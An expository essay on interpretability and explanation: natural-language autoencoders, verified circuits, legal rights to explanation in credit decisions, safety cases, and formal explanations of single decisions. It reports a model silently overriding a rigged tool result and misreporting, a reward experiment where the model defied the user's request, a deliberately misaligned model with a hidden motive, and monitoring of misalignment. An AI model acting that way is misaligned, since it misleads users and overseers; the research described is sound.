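A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The pair first learns to imitate another model's summaries, which brings its score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score does not measure whether the text is true or readable.

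### A tool that gave the wrong answer

Before Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one test, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

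This could have been a deliberate attempt to mislead the user, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at successive tokens. The translations suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

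They then built an attribution graph as a separate check. A feature for "ends with 91" was active across the original problem, before the tool ran, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the final answer, but the first had the stronger effect. This supports the account of how the model came to answer 491 instead of the tool's result. The graph provides no evidence about deception, so that part of the explanation still depends on which words appear in the translations and where.

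A more direct test is to edit a translation and see whether the model's output changes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The translation of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that translation, and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that one token. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

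Adding a vector made from text about mice might make "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned. The researchers addressed this objection in another experiment, in which a hidden formula rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. When they edited the translation to say that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is better evidence because the edit did not contain the answer. But the original behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

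### Identifying an activation without describing it

Translations often contain false details. One translation for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction cannot rule out such errors, since a sentence can carry enough information to pick out an activation and still misdescribe it. For example, if the verbaliser wrote "Korean kings" whenever a passage was about Korean tax records, the reconstructor could learn what this meant and score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing a translation, or putting it into French, lowers the score only slightly. This makes a hidden code unlikely, but it does not rule out errors like "Korean kings", which would remain in the French version.

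Some evidence suggests that identifying an activation is different from describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a decoder by Chalnev whose texts could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a translation damages the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. The effect is too noisy to show whether a given claim is true. In practice, they look for themes that recur at several tokens and confirm them by other methods.

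Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that two texts can describe different ranges of possible activations with the same average. The usual training cannot favour one text over the other, because a reconstructor that outputs a single activation does equally well with either. Lek and colleagues train on the whole range instead, which slowed the growth of false claims in three families of open models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of whether translations reveal that a model knows it is making something up, but the results depend so much on the random seed that the researchers don't use the test to compare versions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a translation separately, but even a claim that passes describes only what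 the activation contains, not what the model does with it.

Some claims have no independent check, such as a claim that a model in a safety test treats the scenario as a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that translations showed signs of this on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed level. The measure seems to change in the expected direction, but a rate of 26% does not mean that the model recognised 26% of the problems as tests.

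Anthropic's researchers have put more effort into tools like these in recent work. For years their main aim was to understand models fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The short timeframe is partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Translations into text are proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and others at Google DeepMind announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

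In one test of how useful the translations currently are, AI agents tried to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. According to Anthropic, agents with translations succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without them. The translations helped considerably, but agents that had them still failed at least 85% of the time.

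### Replacing the sample with a proof

Circuits have a weakness that verifiers can address. Researchers normally test a circuit on a finite sample of inputs, and it may stop matching the network as soon as an input changes slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require agreement on every input z in a continuous region:

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ.

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the network with everything outside the circuit C held at fixed values, and δ is the largest difference allowed between their outputs. The region consists of all images within a small distance of those in a given batch. To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues combine the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches the region for an input that makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. To find a circuit,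 they start with the whole network and try removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can prove that the condition still holds.

They applied this to image classifiers of the kind used in the verification competition and compared the results with circuits that the same procedure found by sampling. The parts are single neurons for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For the other datasets, the parts are convolutional filters, which are groups of neurons that detect one pattern across an image.

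| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

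Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of the circuits it produced failed somewhere in the region. None of the proved circuits failed there, and they were only slightly larger. Most of the sampled circuits must therefore have been missing a few necessary parts.

Patching raises a similar problem, because a circuit that works when the rest of the network is set to zero may fail when the rest takes other values. Hadad and colleagues also used the verifier to check circuits against every combination of values the rest of the network can reach on inputs in the region. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found with zero patching passed this test.

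These guarantees depend on the verifier's code being correct and cover only inputs close to chosen images. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models, so nobody can yet prove similar guarantees for the model that output 491.

### Two circuits, one function

Even complete agreement does not establish how a network works. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has six parts and combines their outputs by exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when an odd number of those outputs are 1.

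- Part 1 outputs x₂.
- Parts 2 and 3 each output x₁.
- Parts 4 and 5 each output x₁ XOR x₂.
- Part 6 always outputs 0.

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network returns x₂. Part 1 alone gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. So do parts 2 and 4 together, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. These two circuits share no parts, and neither works if a part is removed. The first explains the network as copying x₂ and ignoring x₁, and the second explains it as comparing the two inputs and then using x₁ to undo the comparison. Testing on inputs can't show which explanation is correct, because both circuits are right on all four. The first circuit is smaller, but the network runs all six parts every time.

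In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and others, asks whether mechanistic interpretability is identifiable in this sense. The XOR network shows that matching outputs is not enough to determine a single explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard, which requires the steps of an explanation to match the network's intermediate activations as well as its outputs. This would exclude an algorithm that matches only the outputs, but it does little to separate the two circuits here, because every part of each circuit computes what its explanation says it does.

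Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that identifiability is critical to understanding why the field is prone to false discoveries. Their title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analyses did not correct for the number of comparisons. Attributions, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. An obvious first test is to run the same method on a random network.

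### Choosing between explanations

Two research teams have also published apparently valid but mutually inconsistent explanations of the same real network, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *Evaluating Explanations*. To help researchers choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect criteria from several philosophical traditions, including Hempel and Oppenheim's. Two of these criteria are essential: an explanation must make predictions that could turn out false, and it must trace a causal chain, step by step, to the behaviour.

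Among explanations that qualify, the most important criteria are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation gives to data that was not available when someone proposed it. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data already observed. Patching up a theory to fit an awkward result usually fails this test, because the patch adds more complexity than accuracy.

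The account of the 491 answer is a fairly good explanation. It is simple and gives the causes in the order they occurred. It was also testable, since the attribution graph might have shown no trace of an early answer. It suggests that the model would override the tool on other sums it can do unaided, so a series of such sums would test its fruitfulness. The claim that the model did not plan to deceive is easier to vary. If a translation doesn't mention deception, either the model did not represent it or the verbaliser left it out, and a defender of the claim could switch between these explanations to fit the evidence.

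The ACAS Xu theorem is simple, and it correctly predicts the network's advice in untested encounters within the stated ranges. It is also highly falsifiable, because a single such encounter in which the network advised something else would refute it. But neither the theorem nor its certificate, whose steps may run from output back to input, gives a causal chain, so the certificate is not a valid mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. The certificate is also complex and easy to vary, since anyone can double all the multipliers at a leaf and the checker will still accept it.

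Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criterion of co-explanation favours explanations that connect separate observations. A mirror symmetry would connect the ACAS Xu network's left and right turns, but a separate certificate for each would not. They find that current interpretability methods often neglect co-explanation, simplicity and general principles. They consider compact proofs, which are much shorter than a check of every input, a promising way to do better.

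| | Interpretability result | Proof certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Certain inputs, parts or internal features account for a behaviour | A network or abstract model meets a specification |
| Coverage | One output, one activation or a sample of inputs | Every input within the stated ranges |
| Guarantee | Usually none; the evidence comes from ablation, steering and prediction | Proof, if the specification, encoding and checker are right |
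| Largest system reached | Commercial language models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 | Small networks, such as an image classifier with seven layers of 250 neurons |
| Intended reader | Researchers and auditors | A proof checker |

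## What explanation do affected people and regulators need?

Proof certificates are for programs to read, and interpretability results are mostly for researchers. Someone refused a loan usually wants to know what counted against them and whether the lender had its facts right. A regulator has to decide whether to allow, restrict or investigate an AI system, and may never look at an individual decision. Laws and technical standards already set out some of what each can ask for, so one can compare a safety proof with actual requirements.

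### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in such checks. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case.

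The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given this information to a person identified as CK. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the EU's highest court what the company had to disclose. The EU court answered in Case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025.

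According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The commentary adds that a detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason.

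A proof certificate would do poorly on this test because it consists of formulas and steps, often thousands of them. A short certificate would do little better, since a safety proof covers all inputs in a range and contains nothing about what happened to CK's data in particular.

The GDPR gives people the right to express their point of view and to contest an automated decision, and the Court reasoned that they cannot do this effectively without an explanation. The Court's test is more practical than the philosophical ones because it depends on what the customer can do with the information.

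The Court also suggested that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The commentary presents this as something companies must explain, but the wording of the press release is weaker. For example, a company might tell a customer that it would have approved her if she had lived at her address for two more years. A verifier can prove such statements, called contrastive explanations, about a single decision.

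Dun & Bradstreet argued that its scoring logic was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court may therefore see the scoring rule even if the customer does not. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

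### Does Article 86 of the AI Act apply yet?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. A person can obtain from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in reaching the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

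The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers a final decision that a loan officer makes after looking at a score. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed many of the Act's duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026. The Future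 of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Omnibus did not change that date, and an online edition of the Act still gives it as the start date for *Article 86*.

Article 86 formally applies now, but it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in one of the delayed sections. A lender could argue that no Annex III system will be high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not yet cover any. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list that already exists.

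The amended text does not settle this, but the lender seems to have the better argument. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use when the delayed rules start, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. It would be odd for a lender to have to give explanations now, then stop having to in December 2027 because its system was already in use. If this reading is right, some lenders may not have to give explanations under Article 86 for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. For now, a refused borrower in the EU would do better to rely on the GDPR and the judgment in CK's case.

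### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires American lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they have a right to receive those reasons. Citing the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach the required score is not enough, according to the rule as quoted in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions.

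The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender has to disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. But it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The comment also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

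This is considerably less than the EU Court requires, because the lender can list the factors without explaining how it used them. But it must list the factors it actually used, so it can't substitute a plausible explanation made up afterwards.

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars that had given lenders further guidance on AI, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records. One, issued in 2022 and quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, warned lenders that they could not excuse themselves by saying their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The other told lenders using AI not to pick inaccurate reasons from a sample checklist.

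The withdrawals did not change the regulation, and the interpretation still requires accurate reasons. The agency did amend Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes concerning lending policies with unequal effects on different groups, statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes, but none concerning refusal notices.

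### A score that never falls when income rises

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 620 − 2·max(40 − I, 0) − 5·max(D − I/4, 0) − 30·M,

where I is yearly income and D is debt, both in thousands of euros, and M is the number of missed payments on file. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 580.

The lender proves that the score never falls when income rises, all else equal. If I goes up while D and M stay the same, 40 − I and D − I/4 both go down, so neither max term can increase. The formula subtracts positive multiples of these terms, so the score cannot decrease.

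For a trained network, the lender would probably need a verifier. The lender could give it two copies of the network with the same inputs except for income, and require copy B's income to be at least as high as copy A's. The verifier would then search for a case where copy B gives the lower score.

An applicant with an income of €32,000, debts of €10,000 and one missed payment loses 16 points for income, 10 for debt and 30 for the missed payment. Her score is 564, and the lender refuses her. What does she learn from the theorem?

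The refused applicant learns that the lender did not refuse her for earning too much. Nobody with a lower income and otherwise identical data could have scored higher. This is useful to know, because a badly trained model could give lower scores to higher incomes in part of the income range, and an applicant refused for that reason would have good grounds to complain.

She does not learn whether her income counted at all. The proof still works if the weights 2 and 5 are replaced by zero, and a lender that gave every applicant a score of 564 could prove the same theorem. The theorem also does not imply what would have changed the result, which would help her decide what to do. She would have scored just over 580 and passed with an income of €37,000, or scored 594 without the missed payment. Clearing all her debt would have raised her score only to 574, so the lender would still have refused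 her.

The words "all else equal" also limit what she can infer about the future. People often get a pay rise by changing jobs. If the lender's model also gave higher scores for more time in the current job, her score could fall after she moved to a better-paid one, even though the theorem was true.

A refusal notice under the American rule would tell her something different. The CFPB's comment describes two acceptable ways for a lender to choose its reasons. It can look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or it can use the average for all applicants. With some invented averages, the comparison might look like this:

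| Factor | Points this applicant lost | Average loss, applicants who just passed | Average loss, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16 | 12 | 17 |
| Debt relative to income | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 10 | 14 |

Missed payments rank first under either method. The second reason, if the lender gives one, is income when it compares the applicant with people who just passed, and debt when it compares her with everyone. A notice that named debt would accurately report a factor the lender had scored, but it could mislead her about what to do, since clearing the debt would not have been enough, while another €5,000 of income would have been. The EU Court suggests stating what would have changed the result, which avoids this problem.

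Both kinds of explanation would draw her attention to the missed payment. If it belongs to someone else with the same name, she can ask the lender to correct its records. The theorem gives her no reason to check for such an error, since it holds whether or not the data about her are true.

### What regulators ask for

A regulator can make better use of the lender's theorem. The proof covers every possible combination of inputs, so it can rule out the possibility that the model treats some higher earners worse. Individual refusal letters could never do this, because there would always be combinations that no applicant had yet presented.

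But regulators usually ask for much more than proof that a system has one property. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it properly. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

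Annex IV sets out the technical file that a provider must prepare for the authorities. The file includes the general logic of the system, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system is meant to optimise, where the training data came from, the testing procedures and signed test reports. A monotonicity proof would fit beside the test reports, but it could not replace the account of the design choices, such as why the lender subtracts 30 points for a missed payment. These documentation duties are also delayed until December 2027 for high-risk systems like the lender's.

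Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority that finds that a high-risk system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require the company to deal with that risk, even if the system complies with the Act. Legislators evidently did not expect the Act's requirements to cover every danger, and a formal specification is usually much narrower than those requirements. To choose a suitable remedy, the authority needs some idea of what is causing the risk. A proof that the system meets its specification may help to exclude some causes, but someone still has to find the actual cause.

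The European Commission has similar powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It can ask a developer for documents. If those aren't enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code where needed. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

Aviation regulators have more experience with formal proofs. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, allows formal analysis to replace some testing. The applicant must justify the method's soundness and its assumptions, and a user of a neural network certificate has to trust much the same things.

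The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has extended its guidance to machine learning. In a 2024 concept paper, it asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting system performs well enough. It sets separate objectives for "operational explainability", which means giving pilots and other users understandable information, when they need it, about how the system produces its results. Proving that a network meets its specification would help a developer provide learning assurance but would not by itself advance the explainability objectives.

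In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could contribute to learning assurance. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft bearing from sensor readings. One property they studied, much like the lender's, was that the estimate should not increase as signs of wear increase. Engineers have good physical reasons to demand this, so a proof of it connects the network's behaviour with something they already understand. The proof does not show how the network arrives at a particular estimate.

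ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers properties such as stability (the output stays the same within a region of inputs), reachability (which outputs or states a system can arrive at) and relevance (how much particular inputs contribute to an output). Relevance comes closest to what a refused applicant wants to know. A company that follows the standard still has to decide which properties matter for its system.

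### A proof as one piece of a safety case

Many safety regulators ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The people who write it divide a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence a reviewer can examine.

For an aircraft that used the ACAS Xu networks, the broad claim might be that the collision-avoidance system makes a crash sufficiently unlikely. Someone would have to argue that the networks give suitable advice, that the sensors report the other aircraft's position accurately, that the software on board matches the networks in the proof, and that pilots follow the advice in time. A proof certificate could be excellent evidence that the advice meets a specification. The other claims need flight tests, software inspections and studies of pilots. The reviewer then has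 to judge whether these claims together justify the broad one.

A safety case therefore explains why a theorem about a network should make anyone more confident about an aircraft, which the certificate cannot do. This explanation is for people to read and criticise. It separates hypothesis from evidence, much as Merry and colleagues propose, but the hypothesis here concerns the safety of a whole system, including its users.

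Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, sets out eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this second claim with four narrower ones, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour.

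A proof could support only small parts of this argument. Anthropic relies partly on sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what a model can do, and someone could in principle prove that a sandbox program never opens an outside connection. But nobody has a specification for "severe misalignment" or a verifier that could check it on a frontier model. One of the eight claims is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. To judge this, reviewers have to ask what threats the company may have overlooked, and a proof about the threats already listed would not help them.

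METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

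Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe, but they disagreed about why, attributing it mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They also thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

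The disagreement about why the models were safe matters a great deal to a regulator. If they were safe because they had been trained well, a more capable model trained the same way might be safe too. If they were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason will stop applying as capabilities improve. Two reviewers could therefore agree that today's model is safe and make opposite decisions about the next one. A regulator with a proof that covered only the present model would likewise not know whether the next one would be safe.

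Reviewers also need access to the evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received an unredacted version. It also assessed a later draft and expected the public version to be changed to match that draft. Criticism can improve an argument in this way, whereas a checker only accepts or rejects a certificate.

METR had much wider access for a later review of the section on AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most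 of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement without being able to test it.

A zero-knowledge proof could let a company prove a claim without revealing the confidential information behind it, but only if the claim is precise enough to prove. Claims about whether AI is accelerating a company's research are not yet that precise.

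### Confidence without an explanation

Some writers think people often ask for explanations when they need good evidence that a system works. The philosopher Alex John London argues this about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood without a settled account of why it helps. Theories about how treatments work have also misled doctors. London concludes that careful tests of a system's accuracy and reliability should usually matter more than whether anyone can explain its decisions.

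Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions the demand more generally, arguing that "interpretability" has no clear single meaning and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified confidence or protection from discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those aims. For instance, if a regulator wants to know that a higher income never lowers a score, a proof would show this better than a description of the network's internal features.

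Joshua Kroll and colleagues developed a version of this idea for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Outsiders may not understand the code, and they cannot tell from it alone whether an organisation used it in a particular case.

Under one cryptographic proposal, a lender would publish a commitment to its scoring rule before making any decisions. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides the rule but prevents the lender from swapping it for another later. For each applicant, the lender would also commit to the data and the result, then provide a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that result. An applicant could check that the lender had not changed the rule for her, and an auditor with the authority to open the commitment could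 examine the rule itself. The lender would not have to reveal the rule to the public.

This seriously addresses the worry that lenders will make arbitrary exceptions or invent reasons afterwards. It also suits the arrangement in CK's case, where the authority or court may see a trade secret that the customer may not. But it would not help the applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment. The lender could prove that it used the rule and data it had committed to and calculated her score of 564 correctly, but the score would still be wrong because the missed payment was not hers. She is the person most likely to spot the mistake, provided that someone tells her what information affected her score.

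London's medical examples also differ from her case. A patient and a doctor normally want the same outcome, and they can watch what happens and change the treatment. A lender and a refused applicant have partly opposed interests, and the lender never finds out whether she would have repaid the loan. Evidence that the model is right 95% of the time may justify the lender in using it, but she can't use that evidence to find out whether she is among the other 5% or to argue an appeal.

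When people have a right to contest a decision, confidence in the system cannot replace reasons. Krishnan could accept this and still say that reasons are valuable only as a means of contesting the decision. That seems right, and it suggests giving an applicant a short, accurate account of what influenced the decision and leaving out the model's internal workings.

The reasons in a lender's letter, however, don't show an applicant whether the lender treats a whole group of people worse, because they cover only her own case. The scoring rule could be unfair even if every letter were accurate and every applicant understood hers. To find out, someone has to examine the rule across all applicants, and a proof or a counterexample is more useful for that than any number of letters.

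## Can the reason for a single decision be proved?

The lender's theorem about income was proved but didn't address the individual applicant's case, which a refusal letter does without proof. Since about 2018, researchers in formal explainable AI have tried to prove explanations of individual decisions. They define the explanation of a single output as a precise claim about the model, then prove it with a verifier or a similar program. The applicant needs to read only the claim, which may be a few words long.

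### Facts that force a decision and changes that reverse it

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a high income and no past default, or a guarantor (someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower can't). The lender refuses an applicant with a low income, no past default and no guarantor.

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, a survey of the field, defines two ways to explain such a decision. Let v be the applicant's list of values, one for each feature, and let κ(x) be the model's output on any input x. An abductive explanation is a set S of features whose values force the output, whatever values the other features take. For every input x,

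if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

S must also be minimal, which means that removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

A contrastive explanation is a set S of features that can change the output while all the others stay as they are. For some input x,

xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside S, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

This set must be minimal too.

For the refused applicant, the abductive explanation is {low income, no guarantor}. Those two facts lead to refusal with or without a past default. Neither is enough alone, because someone with a low income might have a guarantor, and someone without a guarantor might have a high income and a clean record. The contrastive explanations are {income} and {guarantor}, since changing either would have got her the loan. This is close to what the EU Court suggested telling customers in CK's case, although the set {income} does not show how much more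 she would need to earn.

The two kinds of explanation determine each other. Every abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Here {income, guarantor} shares a feature with both {income} and {guarantor}, and no smaller set does. The overlap is necessary because if the fixed features included none of those in some contrastive explanation, all of that explanation's features would still be free to change, so the decision could change too.

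### Freeing one feature at a time

The basic algorithm for finding an abductive explanation starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value. It frees one feature and uses a verifier to check whether the output can now change. It fixes the feature again if the output can change, leaves it free otherwise, and then moves on to the next feature.

| Feature tested | Free to vary | Can the decision change? | Result |
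|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Income | Yes, a high income leads to approval | Keep fixed |
| Past default | Past default | No | Leave free |
| Guarantor | Past default, guarantor | Yes, a guarantor leads to approval | Keep fixed |

One pass through the features is enough, because freeing more features can only create more ways for the output to change. A feature that had to stay fixed early on would therefore still have to stay fixed at the end.

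Each question to the verifier is an ordinary specification that gives every fixed feature a single value and every free feature a range. A "no" is a theorem, and a proof-producing verifier could supply a certificate for it. However, Marques-Silva notes that early work on certified explanations covered only monotonic models, such as a score that never falls when income rises. If the answer is "yes", the verifier also returns a counterexample, in this case a description of an applicant whom the lender would approve. The counterexample may also change features that the algorithm has already freed, so reducing it to a contrastive explanation can take further work.

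### From handwritten digits to credit data

Fast algorithms exist for decision trees and several other simple kinds of model. Neural networks are much harder, because the algorithm calls the verifier once per feature and each call may take a very long time. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) report in *VERIX* that an early study could explain only networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that told two handwritten digits apart. Their own tool, VeriX, used Marabou to explain larger image classifiers. It limits how much the brightness of each free pixel can change, which makes the verifier's task easier. With a limit of 5%, it kept an average of 181 of the 784 pixels in MNIST digits and took about three minutes per image. Some of the pixels it kept were in the background. To classify a "2", for example, a network may need some of the background to stay black, because white pixels there could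 turn the digit into a "0" or a "3".

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, the successor to VeriX. VeriX+ lets pixels vary in batches, starting with those least likely to matter, and splits a batch only if the output can change. On one MNIST network, these changes cut the average time from 439 seconds to 42. On another, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for wrong ones, so size alone can warn that an answer may be wrong.

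*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) saves time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network is an over-approximation, so any set of pixels that forces its output also forces the output of the original. If the proof fails on the smaller network, the algorithm runs the counterexample on the original. If the output of the original doesn't change, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. On traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, this reduced the average time from 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours.

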